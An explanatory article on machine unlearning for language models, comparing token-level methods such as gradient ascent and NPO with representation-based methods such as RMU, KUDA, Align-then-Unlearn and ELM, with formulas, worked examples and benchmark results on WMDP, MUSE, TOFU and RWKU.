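# Unlearning a concept by moving a language model away from the concept's embedding

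## Unlearning by tokens and unlearning by meaning

Machine unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. For a large language model, that knowledge might be a person's address, the text of a novel, or laboratory know-how that would help someone build a biological weapon. The model should keep the rest of its knowledge. Most methods make particular words less probable. Newer methods target meaning instead, representing the unwanted concept as one vector (a list of numbers) and training the model until the meanings it predicts no longer resemble that vector.

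### What unlearning is for

Language models memorise parts of their training text and can repeat them. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites the chatbot Iruda, which drew a lawsuit in 2021 after it generated real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased, but it is unclear how a developer should honour that right once the data has affected billions of parameters. Copyright raises a similar problem. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over their articles. It also reports that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI EUR 15 million in 2024, though a court later overturned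 the decision.

With hazardous knowledge, the worry is that a model could help someone past the bottlenecks in developing a biological weapon, an ability that doesn't come from any single document. The boundaries of such knowledge are also harder to define. Partly for that reason, *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) builds its unlearning benchmark around 200 famous people, because knowledge about a person has clearer boundaries. One target is the novelist Stephen King. A model that has forgotten King should be unable to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to say who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Facts like the second one, which are closely related to the target but outside it, are called neighbour knowledge.

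Researchers' ideal for unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the texts to be forgotten. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning as bringing the model's output probabilities as close as possible to those of a model that never had the forgotten data. But retraining a large model is very expensive, and a developer would have to do it again for each new batch of requests. It also requires the full training set, which outsiders working with an open model usually lack. Someone would also have to find every text to delete. A fact about King may come from a great many pages, and Jin and colleagues compare the search for all of them to looking for a needle in a haystack. So in practice, unlearning means briefly training the existing model further, in the hope of getting close to the retrained one.

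### Lowering the probability of tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, each layer of the model computes a vector called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response. The notation $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ denotes the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the response $y$ after the prompt $x$. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to raise this probability for the training text.

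Gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards. Earlier work on unlearning in deep networks had mostly dealt with image classifiers and with whole classes of picture, such as cats or ships. Jang and colleagues applied the idea to chosen sequences of tokens in language models. The developer collects a forget set $D_f$, the texts or questions that express the unwanted knowledge, and minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

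This loss has a weakness, which is that it has no lower bound. Cutting the probability of an answer from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss by about 2.3, and cutting it from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers it by another 2.3, so training keeps changing the parameters long after the model has stopped giving the answer. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the outcome catastrophic collapse, in which general ability drops towards zero and the output turns to gibberish. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case in which a model asked what a fictitious author's parents did for a living wrote the word "always" over and over, and the standard automatic scores counted this as perfect forgetting.

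Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is the repair that Zhang and colleagues proposed. They started from preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and kept only the worse ones, namely the answers in the forget set. The loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log\big(1+\rho^{\beta}\big)\big],\qquad \rho=\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

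where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. The difference is easiest to see in the gradient, which is the gradient of the first loss multiplied, for each example, by the weight

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start of training, the two models are identical and the weight is 1, as in gradient ascent. The weight shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, it is 0.18 once the answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and 0.02 at a hundredth. For a simple logistic-regression model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters drift away in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. As $\beta$ approaches zero,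 the gradient of NPO approaches that of gradient ascent.

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that NPO is weak because it measures progress only by distance from the original model, so it can put effort into answers that were nearly forgotten to begin with and too little into those the model had memorised well.

Both losses say only what should go. Developers therefore usually add a retain loss, which is the ordinary training loss on a second collection of texts, the retain set $D_r$:

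$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $L_{\text{forget}}$ is either of the two losses above and $\lambda$ sets how much preservation counts. A common variant penalises the difference between the new model's token probabilities and the original model's on the same retain texts. A moderate retain loss can improve both forgetting and utility, the model's general ability after unlearning. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss used with NPO, forgetting at first improved as well, and got worse only at larger weights. They guess that the retain loss keeps the sentence patterns intact while NPO removes the particular facts.

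### Two complaints

The first objection to token-level unlearning is that neither forget loss contains anything that represents Stephen King. Each contains only $D_f$, a finite set of token sequences, so the target is whatever those sequences cover. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) raises this objection for harmful content, arguing that the usual set-up assumes a complete list of the expressions to erase, which nobody can draw up in advance. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, describe the problem as lopsided generalisation. The forget set is finite, but forgetting has to hold for every way of asking about the same facts, while the set of things to keep is everything else the model has learned, which no one can write down.

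A list of sequences can also cover too much. Peleg and colleagues had models unlearn the Challenger space shuttle disaster, then asked them for the first repeated letter in the word "Challenger". When the word appeared only in the forget set of the training data, every method they tried except their own led to a wrong or garbled answer, because the training had made the models unlearn the word as well as the event.

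The second complaint is that people can ask for the same fact in other words. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, illustrate it with King's year of birth, 1947. Someone who wants that fact from a model can write:

- When was Stephen King born?
- Stephen King was born in the year ____.
- In which year was Stephen King born? (A) 1947 (B) 1952 (C) 1958

Suppose the forget set contains only questions like the first, with a refusal as the new answer. The model may learn to refuse when a prompt looks like a direct question, but still fill in the blank. Gradient ascent and NPO carry over better to the second form because they lower the probability of the token "1947" itself wherever King is the subject. They fail on the third form because the right answer is "A", and nothing in the forget set made "A" less likely. Changing the format takes no special skill, and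 Ye and colleagues assume a user who can only type ordinary questions in various formats. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes the same kind of problem, where a model passes standard tests but fails when the questions are changed.

The model can also produce rewordings itself. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so when training makes one response less likely, others become more likely. Suppose a model gives probability 0.7 to "He was born in 1947", 0.2 to "King's year of birth is 1947", and 0.1 to everything else. If training drives the first to zero and the others keep their proportions, the second rises to about 0.67. The model no longer produces the forbidden sentence, but its most likely response still contains the fact. Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect and argue that the displaced probability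 tends to go to close paraphrases, because those were already the most likely alternatives. In their example, training with NPO changed a model's output from the statement that the fictitious novelist Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience" to the statement that she mainly writes in English.

These complaints are serious, but it isn't clear that they require giving up on tokens. Li and colleagues still work with token probabilities, but they also suppress the model's own most confident answers, so that the closest paraphrases become less likely along with the original. Peleg and colleagues report that most existing methods did much better with more varied training questions and with retain questions that marked the boundary more finely. To that extent, the problem is more in the data than in the loss. These repairs don't resolve the first complaint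 in its basic form, because a better forget set is still a list and the developer still has to think of what belongs on it.

### A concept as one vector

The other solution is to target what the three questions about King have in common. This requires a representation in which texts with similar meanings are close together even when they share few words. A text encoder, which is a separate model, provides this by turning a piece of text, such as a name or a paragraph, into a single vector that represents its meaning. In the approach described here, the encoder's parameters stay fixed.

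The usual measure of closeness between two such vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for opposite ones. Real encoders use hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose an encoder gives "Stephen King" the vector (3, 4) and "the author of *The Shining*" the vector (4, 3). The product in the numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If "the rules of tennis" gets (−4, 3), its product with (3, 4) is −12 + 12 = 0, so the similarity is also 0. The vectors' lengths don't affect the similarity, so doubling (4, 3) to (8, 6) leaves it at 0.96.

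To unlearn by meaning, the developer picks a phrase that names the concept, such as "Stephen King", and the text encoder turns it into one vector, the target embedding. A small network added to the language model uses the hidden states to estimate the vector that the encoder would give to the upcoming words. Training then changes the language model itself, with a penalty whenever the estimate is too similar to the target embedding. This loss pushes the model away from a point in a space of meanings and does not refer to any particular answer.

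In principle, this addresses both complaints. The developer names the concept instead of listing its expressions, and two sentences that say the same thing about King should produce similar vectors and so attract a similar penalty. But in the multiple-choice question the upcoming text is a single letter, and the encoder's vector for "A" may not be close to the one for "Stephen King". The method will help there only if pushing the predicted meanings away also disturbs whatever the model uses to recall the date. The method could also damage neighbour knowledge. The cast of *The Shining* is close to King in meaning, and a penalty on closeness includes no separate means of preserving those facts.

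Earlier methods also made models forget by changing their internal states. RMU, which Xu and colleagues describe among the standard methods, trains a model to move its hidden states on the forget texts towards a fixed random vector. That vector has no meaning, and the forget texts alone define what the model should forget. The newer approach uses a meaningful vector to define what to forget.

The clearest example is *Align-then-Unlearn*, which Spohn, Girrbach and colleagues published in June 2025. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted the paper for its 2025 Workshop on Machine Unlearning for Generative AI. The paper starts from the two complaints above, that methods aimed at specific output sequences often fail to remove the knowledge completely and that a rephrased prompt can get around them. In the first stage, "align", the added network learns to predict the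 encoder's vectors for upcoming text. The second stage, "unlearn", fine-tunes the language model to make those predictions less similar to the target embedding.

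## Choosing the vector that stands for the concept

Align-then-Unlearn gets its target embedding by encoding a name. Other methods that unlearn through vectors also train the model to move towards or away from a reference vector. RMU draws this vector at random, while KUDA, a method from February 2026, uses the hidden states that the model computed before unlearning began. The choice of vector determines what data the developer has to collect and whether anyone can tell from the vector what the model is supposed to forget.

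### A random direction

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is the oldest of these methods. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it alongside a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for hazardous knowledge. The developer chooses one layer of the model, draws a random vector $u$ of length 1, and minimises

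$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\lVert h(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\lVert h(x)-h_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $h(x)$ is the hidden state for text $x$ at the chosen layer, and $h_{\text{orig}}(x)$ is the same hidden state in a frozen copy of the original model. The constant $c$ sets the length of the target, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on retention. The first term moves the hidden states of the forget texts towards $cu$, and the second keeps those of the retain texts close to their original values. For hazardous biology, the forget texts come from research papers and the retain texts from Wikipedia. The vector $u$ is unrelated to biology, so it would work equally well for making a model forget another subject, such as cooking.

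It isn't obvious why aiming at a meaningless vector should make a model forget anything. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, offer an explanation. Suppose that training succeeds and every token of a forget text ends up with the hidden state $cu+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small random error. Let $g$ stand for all the later layers and $W$ for the matrix that turns the last hidden state into one score, or logit, per token. The logits are then approximately

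$$W g(cu+\varepsilon)\approx W g(cu)+W J\varepsilon ,$$

where $J$ is the derivative of $g$ at $cu$. The term $Wg(cu)$ is the same for every prompt about the forgotten subject, and the other term is noise, so the logits no longer depend on what the user asked. Dang and colleagues checked this on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by recording the highest logit for each of 30 generated tokens on 3,260 WMDP questions. After RMU, the highest logits were generally lower and varied less. The model had become less confident in any token at all, which fits the wrong or nonsensical answers that it gives.

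RMU works less well in the middle and later layers because the target has a fixed length $c$, and the forget loss fails to converge when a hidden state is longer than $c$. Dang and colleagues' Adaptive RMU addresses this by scaling the target to each text, using $\beta\lVert h_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert u$, where $\beta$ is a constant. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) instead tries the original hidden state plus a random step as the target.

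RMU also does more to the hidden states than forgetting requires. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split its forget term into two parts. For hidden states $z_1,\dots,z_m$ with mean $\bar z$,

$$\frac1m\sum_j\lVert z_j-cu\rVert^2=\lVert\bar z-cu\rVert^2+\frac1m\sum_j\lVert z_j-\bar z\rVert^2 .$$

Pulling hidden states toward a target vector moves their average to the target and squeezes them all into a single point. For example, a fictitious author might have a father who was a florist and a mother who was a game developer. If both facts end up at the same point, the later layers receive the same input for either parent, and the model has to answer both questions alike. Shkabrii and colleagues argue that forgetting only requires hidden states to carry no information about which token comes next. Their method, PINT, minimises a measure of statistical dependence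 between hidden states and next tokens, without a target vector. The model can then give the two parents different wrong jobs, such as actor and literature professor. PINT had the best average trade-off between forgetting and utility across eight settings, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces the random vector $u$ with one that represents truthfulness inside the model. Models trained this way still unlearned the WMDP material, and they also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. So the direction doesn't need a meaning for forgetting to work, but any meaning it has can affect the model's other behaviour. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes methods like RMU for disturbing hidden states regardless of which features of the text they encode.

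### The model's own original hidden states

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, drop the destination and keep only the point of departure. For each forget text, the reference vector is the hidden state that the original model computed for that text. Training reduces the cosine similarity between the new hidden state and the old one:

$$L_f=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(1-d(x))\big)\Big],\qquad d(x)=\cos\big(h(x),h_{\text{orig}}(x)\big),$$

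where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The form comes from NPO, with a similarity between hidden states where NPO has a ratio of probabilities. As with NPO, the derivative shows how the pressure fades. The slope of the loss with respect to $d$ is $2\sigma(-\beta(1-d))$, which equals 1 when the two hidden states point the same way. Once they are at right angles, the slope is still 0.95 if $\beta=0.1$ but only 0.24 if $\beta=2$. This agrees with the finding of Fang and colleagues that smaller values of $\beta$ make the model forget more and damage it more.

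KUDA needs a forget set and a retain set, like RMU, but no text encoder. Its reference vectors have some meaning, since each one is the model's representation of a particular passage before unlearning. But that representation encodes the passage's grammar and style as well as its dangerous content, so moving away from it disturbs all three. To limit the damage, KUDA uses a retain loss that penalises movement of the hidden states on retain texts, and two further steps that restrict which parameters change and how.

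The first step is to choose layers. Each layer of the model contains an attention component, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which earlier research had identified as the main store of facts. To find the layers whose feed-forward networks matter most, Fang and colleagues use causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a factual prompt and record every component's output.
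2. Add noise to the prompt's input vectors, so that the model no longer produces the right answer.
3. Keep the noise, restore one component's original output at a time, and measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers.

They do this once per model, on 1,000 factual statements, which takes two to three hours. They then look for a run of neighbouring layers in which more than half are among the top scorers, starting at the middle of the top-scoring group and moving deeper. In their layer experiments, this selected layers 6 to 9. Training changes only the last matrix of each selected layer's feed-forward network. Choosing middle or deep layers instead left much of the knowledge in place.

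KUDA then projects every gradient onto a set of allowed directions before updating the parameters. Suppose the retain texts only produce inputs of the form $(a,0)$ at some matrix. A change to the matrix that acts only on the second coordinate, however large, leaves the output for those texts unchanged. The directions of such changes form the null space of the retained inputs. In a real model, hazardous and harmless knowledge share many directions, so keeping strictly to the null space would block most of the forgetting. KUDA therefore also allows directions that are only weakly present in the retained inputs.

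On WMDP, a model that guesses gets 25%, so that is the ideal score after unlearning. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, measures what general knowledge is left. Fang and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | WMDP: original | WMDP: RMU | WMDP: KUDA | MMLU: original | MMLU: RMU | MMLU: KUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 51.6 | 28.4 | 28.0 | 58.1 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
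| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 | 27.7 | 26.3 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 60.6 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 56.5 | 35.3 | 27.1 | 73.0 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

The two methods are nearly level on Zephyr, and KUDA is well ahead on Qwen, the newest of the models.

Fang and colleagues also used MUSE, a benchmark that tests whether a model can forget either the Harry Potter books or a collection of BBC news articles. On the books, KUDA cut the score for reproducing the text word for word from 99.6 to 0.05. The score on questions about retained material fell from 67.0 to 62.0 with KUDA and to 58.4 with RMU. On the news articles, the retained score fell from 55.0 to only 53.1 with KUDA and to 39.0 with RMU. But KUDA overshot on questions about the forgotten articles, where its score fell from 63.4 to 0.3, while a model never trained on those articles scores 33.3. MUSE counts any score below 33.3 as success. If the aim is instead to match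 the model that never trained on the articles, KUDA's score is slightly further off than the original model's.

Fang and colleagues' ablations show that the gain comes from combining KUDA's forget loss with the projection. Moving away from the original hidden states isn't much better by itself than moving towards a random vector. They repeated the WMDP test with harmless texts from neighbouring fields as the retain set, and swapped KUDA's parts for RMU's. With an ordinary weighted retain loss and no projection, KUDA's forget loss left MMLU at 52.5 and RMU's left it at 51.9, with similar forgetting. Adding the projection raised KUDA's score to 55.5 and lowered RMU's slightly, to 51.2. On the Harry Potter books without the projection, RMU's loss retained more than KUDA's. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which also uses a null-space projection, reports lower WMDP accuracy than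 RMU on Zephyr-7B and on the smaller Phi-1.5B, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

### The embedding of a name

Neither a random vector nor a collection of old hidden states can tell a developer what the model will forget. The target embedding in Align-then-Unlearn can, at least roughly. It is $e_{\text{target}}=\mathrm{Enc}(\text{“Stephen King”})$, where $\mathrm{Enc}$ is the frozen text encoder, and training minimises

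$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ \cos(\hat e_t,e_{\text{target}})-\tau\big)\big].$$

Here $\hat e_t$ is the predicted embedding at position $t$, and the threshold $\tau$ is the similarity below which the penalty stops.

The developer can examine this target before training starts. Suppose the encoder puts "Stephen King" almost as close to "Dean Koontz", another horror writer, as to "the author of *Carrie*". Then the penalty will probably spread to Koontz, and the developer can try a narrower description. The target is also easy to change. To make the model forget Warren Buffett instead, the developer encodes his name and doesn't need any example texts, whereas changing the target in RMU or KUDA requires collecting different texts. Align-then-Unlearn doesn't show what happened inside the model, however. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) argues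 that nobody can interpret the changes RMU makes to a model's parameters, and this criticism applies equally to changes made with a named target.

The method saves only some of the work of preparing data, because it still depends on suitable texts. The loss is averaged over texts, and a model processing text about tennis rarely predicts anything that resembles King, so the penalty would be zero almost everywhere on general text. Spohn and colleagues trained on the RWKU benchmark's forget corpus. Its texts prompt the model to predict things about the person, and the vector determines which of those predictions to penalise. Nobody has to write out the questions and answers that the model should forget, so their claim to avoid "extensive dataset curation" seems fair to that extent. But their experiments don't show that a name is enough without suitable texts.

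A name's embedding also depends on what the encoder learned in its own training. Spohn and colleagues avoided TOFU, a benchmark built on 200 fictitious authors, for this reason. Researchers fine-tune a language model on the authors' invented biographies and then try to remove them, which gives a clean comparison with the model before fine-tuning. But the encoder was not trained on these biographies, so its vector for an invented name can reflect only the words in the name, not the books or parents in the biography. The same problem probably arises when a private citizen asks a company to delete their data. A fuller description might help, as might training the encoder on the same biographies. KUDA avoids the problem because its reference vectors come from the model that learned the facts, and Fang and colleagues report complete forgetting on TOFU.

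Names can also be ambiguous. "Michael Jordan" is both a basketball player and a well-known machine learning researcher, but the encoder gives the name a single vector, which presumably reflects mostly the basketball player. The developer can easily fix this by writing "Michael Jordan, the statistician" and checking that the vector has moved.

A harder problem is that the penalty may miss an answer written out in full because, like the letter "A" in the multiple-choice question, the answer may be too far from King's name. Stephen King comes from Portland, Maine, so after the words "Stephen King was born in", the model should predict an embedding close to the encoder's vector for "Portland, Maine", which need not be near the one for "Stephen King". If the similarity is already below $\tau$, the penalty is zero and training at that position does not suppress the fact. After the prompt "The author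 of *The Shining* is", the upcoming words are King's name, so the similarity is high and the penalty applies in full. The method is therefore likely to be better at suppressing King's name than at suppressing facts about him. This expectation comes from the formula, not from an experiment. It could be wrong because the predicted embedding covers several upcoming tokens, which may mention King again, and because training at other positions may still disturb the model's recall.

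### One vector or many

The Portland example suggests that a single point may be too small a target. The best evidence comes from image generators. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call a keyword a "narrow point estimate" of a concept. They work with diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step, guided by an embedding of the prompt. A common way to erase a person from such a model is to train it so that "a photo of Barack Obama" gives the result that "a photo of a man" used to give. A user can get around this by asking for the first Black US president. Erasing one concept can also weaken another, as happens with "man" and "woman" because their embeddings overlap so much.

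Pham and colleagues' method, Diversified Unlearning, replaces the single prompt with a set, usually 20 per concept, that puts the target in ordinary situations such as waving or smiling. A language model writes the prompts, and the researchers keep only those that reliably produce the person. They added this to five existing erasure methods and erased ten celebrities at once. A vision model then rated, as a percentage, how much the pictures still resembled each celebrity. Diversified Unlearning lowered the rating for all five methods, for example from 29.5 to 13.5 for ACE. For AP, the rating fell from 13.6 to 6.1, while the rating for celebrities the model should still be able to draw rose from 15.0 to 51.2. When the researchers added noise to bring the erased faces back, the resemblance reached 39.6 with plain AP and only 14.9 with the diversified version.

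Diversifying the prompts didn't always help. With a method called UCE, preservation of other celebrities fell from 31.4 to 24.4, and erasure of the video-game character Mario got slightly worse. With ACE, more nudity remained in the pictures. Very detailed prompts also weakened the erasure. One described the actor Henry Cavill jogging across a bridge at dawn beside a man in a campaign T-shirt, with so many other details that little of the training signal concerned Cavill.

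The obvious counterpart for a language model would be to encode twenty descriptions of King and penalise similarity to the nearest one. Averaging them into one vector looks less promising. When Pham and colleagues blended context into the target's embedding for UCE, raising the context's weight from 0.1% to 10% lowered the preservation score from 24.4 to 13.1. A set of descriptions could catch "Portland, Maine" if one of them mentioned King's birthplace, but the developer would then be drawing up a list again, which using the name was supposed to avoid.

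Pham and colleagues also found that their image model usually still drew the right concept after they added noise to the prompt's embedding, so a concept seems to take up an area around its name and not just one point. In a December 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny proposes defining a concept as a finite region $\mathcal U$ of the model's embedding space. Each candidate set of texts covers some part of $\mathcal U$. The task is to find the smallest collection of sets that covers all of it and give that collection to an existing unlearning method.

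To find texts about the concept, the developer would start from a small seed set, such as passages from the Harry Potter books, and trace which parts of the model produce the concept. Activating those parts while the model completes random prompts should yield new texts about it. The developer would then discard any that are badly written or whose embeddings lie too far from the seed set. This would make it possible to measure whether a forget set is complete. But this is an untested proposal for future work, and it requires the developer to know where the concept's region of embedding space ends, which may be as hard as listing the texts.

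### Defining a concept without a vector

Two other methods also let the developer start from a name or a short phrase, but they get the rest of the definition from the language model that is to forget. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, use the model as a classifier, in a method called ELM. They write two prefixes, one presenting the text as the work of an expert in bioweapons ($c_-$) and the other as the work of a novice ($c_+$). The model should then continue dangerous texts with the probabilities

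$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\ \propto\ P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t\mid c_+,x_{<t})}{P(x_t\mid c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta},$$

where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it and $\eta$ sets the strength. By Bayes' rule, the fraction measures how strongly the token suggests a novice as opposed to an expert. Suppose the original model gives a technical term probability 0.6 and a vague word 0.4. With the expert prefix the figures are 0.8 and 0.2, and with the novice prefix 0.2 and 0.8. For $\eta=1$, the technical term gets 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and the vague word 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. After rescaling so that the two add up to one, the technical term's probability is about 0.09.

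ELM trains small added matrices in the early layers to reproduce these probabilities, with a retain loss for other texts. It still needs examples, and Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 short passages for biology, 1,000 for cybersecurity and 3,000 for Harry Potter. On Zephyr-7B, the score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.4 to 29.7, about the same as with RMU, and MMLU fell from 58.5 to 56.6, slightly lower than RMU's 57.5. The methods differed more clearly in fluency. Measured with a separate language model, ELM's answers about the erased subject had a perplexity of 10.9, against 24.8 for RMU's, which means they were much more predictable as English. ELM's target is a distribution over plausible next words, whereas RMU's is an intermediate activation that ordinary text never produces.

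On Llama-3-8B the gap looks much larger, with biology scores of 33.3 for ELM and 49.4 for RMU. But Fang and colleagues brought RMU down to 30.0 on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, so some of that difference may come from how carefully each team tuned RMU. On multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter, ELM cut accuracy from 66.4 to 38.3, still well above the 25 expected from guessing. Gandikota and colleagues also acknowledge that ELM causes some loss on neighbouring subjects and that its answers are fluent but don't always make sense.

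ELM's tests don't measure one advantage it has over a text encoder. A model that has learned about a fictitious author should be able to identify which continuations fit the author's biography, even though no outside encoder has been trained on text about that author.

In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) define a concept as an entity together with every knowledge triplet in which it appears. A triplet consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as ("Harry Potter", "studied at", "Hogwarts"). To forget a concept, the model should not produce the name when a prompt gives the facts, or the facts when a prompt gives the name, and they test these two requirements separately. A birthplace in Maine is another triplet, so this definition includes it, while similarity to a name may miss it.

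The model generates the list itself. In each round of training, the developer prompts the current model for triplets about the target, and the original model checks them. Gradient ascent or NPO then lowers the probability of the part of each triplet that follows the name. A second loss lowers the probability of whole descriptions of the target, which the original model generated at the start. On 30 real people, with Mistral-7B and gradient ascent, accuracy on the target's name and on facts about the target both fell to zero. These scores count only questions that the model could answer beforehand. For people the model was meant to retain, accuracy on facts was 84.0%, compared with 12.4% for gradient ascent on Wikipedia articles about the targets. The method also worked on TOFU's fictitious authors.

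Both losses were necessary. With triplets alone, the model still produced the target's name 80.1% of the time. With descriptions alone, it forgot everything about the target, but its accuracy on facts about other people dropped to 33.1%. Mistral-7B's lists covered only 38% of the facts it could recall, and Llama-3.1-8B's covered 43%. When Yamashita and colleagues supplied a list of relations to ask about, such as place of birth or occupation, coverage rose to about 88% and the models kept more of their other knowledge. Supplying relations works for people, whose biographies cover similar topics, but it doesn't extend to procedural knowledge such as how to make a bomb, which doesn't break down naturally into a subject, a relation and an object. Yamashita and colleagues leave procedural knowledge for future work.

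## Training a module to predict the meaning of the next words

The language model has no internal vector that can be compared directly with the target embedding, so Align-then-Unlearn adds a small network, called the prediction head, to produce one. The "align" stage trains this head without changing the language model.

### Why hidden states need translating

Spohn and colleagues used Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. According to Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), each of its hidden states has 3,072 numbers. Each vector from their text encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, has 768. Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors number by number, so it isn't defined for a hidden state and an encoder vector.

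Even if the encoder's vectors and the language model's hidden states had the same number of coordinates, comparing them directly wouldn't work, because what each coordinate represents is an arbitrary result of training. For example, a two-dimensional encoder might give "Stephen King" the vector (1, 0), and the language model's hidden state just before his name might also be (1, 0), so their similarity would be 1. If the encoder's two coordinates were swapped for every text, all the similarities between texts would stay the same, so the encoder would be as good as before. But King's vector would now be (0, 1), and its similarity to the hidden state would be 0.

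The two kinds of vector also describe different text. The encoder summarises words it has read, while the language model uses a hidden state to predict words it hasn't reached. So the head has to predict the meaning of upcoming words as well as convert one kind of vector into the other. That is possible only if hidden states carry information about more than the next token. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) starts from the observation that they do, and trains ordinary language models to produce several tokens at once.

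### The alignment phase

Training repeats the following steps over many texts:

1. The language model reads a text $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and computes the hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_T$ at a chosen layer.
2. At each position $t$, the head $E$ uses the hidden states up to that point to compute the predicted embedding $\hat e_t=E(h_1,\dots,h_t)$.
3. The text encoder reads only the next $k$ tokens, $x_{t+1},\dots,x_{t+k}$, and produces the reference embedding $e_t$.
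4. The loss compares the two vectors: $L_{\text{align}}=1-\cos(\hat e_t,e_t)$.
5. Training adjusts the head's parameters to lower the average loss. The parameters of the language model and the encoder stay fixed.

Spohn and colleagues illustrate this with the words "Water boils at 100" and a window of $k=3$, counting each word as one token. When the model has read "Water", the window is "boils at 100". The encoder turns this window into one vector, say (0, 1), and the head has to predict its direction from the hidden state for "Water". If the head produces (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. If further training changes the prediction to (0.6, 0.8), the loss falls to 0.2. At the next position, the window is "at 100" and the word that follows.

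The encoder never reads "Water" in this example, and a similar omission can cause problems when unlearning a person. In a biography of King, many windows will refer to him only as "he". The reference embedding for "he sold his first novel" doesn't identify King, so a well-trained head should predict a vector for an unspecified novelist. A passage that is plainly about King may therefore produce predictions that are not very close to the embedding of his name. This follows from how the method builds its reference embeddings, but Spohn and colleagues don't measure how much it matters.

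Even a perfect head can't bring the loss to zero, because most texts could continue in several ways. If every vector has length 1, the expected loss at a position is $1-\hat e_t\cdot m_t$, where $m_t$ is the average of the reference embeddings over the possible continuations. The best prediction points in the direction of $m_t$. Suppose the next words are "Stephen King" with probability $p$ and otherwise something unrelated, with a vector at right angles to King's. The best prediction's similarity to King's vector is then

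$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}},$$

which is 0.99 for $p=0.9$, 0.71 for $p=0.5$ and 0.11 for $p=0.1$. This is what makes the head useful. Its similarity to the target embedding rises and falls with how strongly the hidden states point to King as the next subject. At $p=0.5$, the loss of the best possible head is still 0.29.

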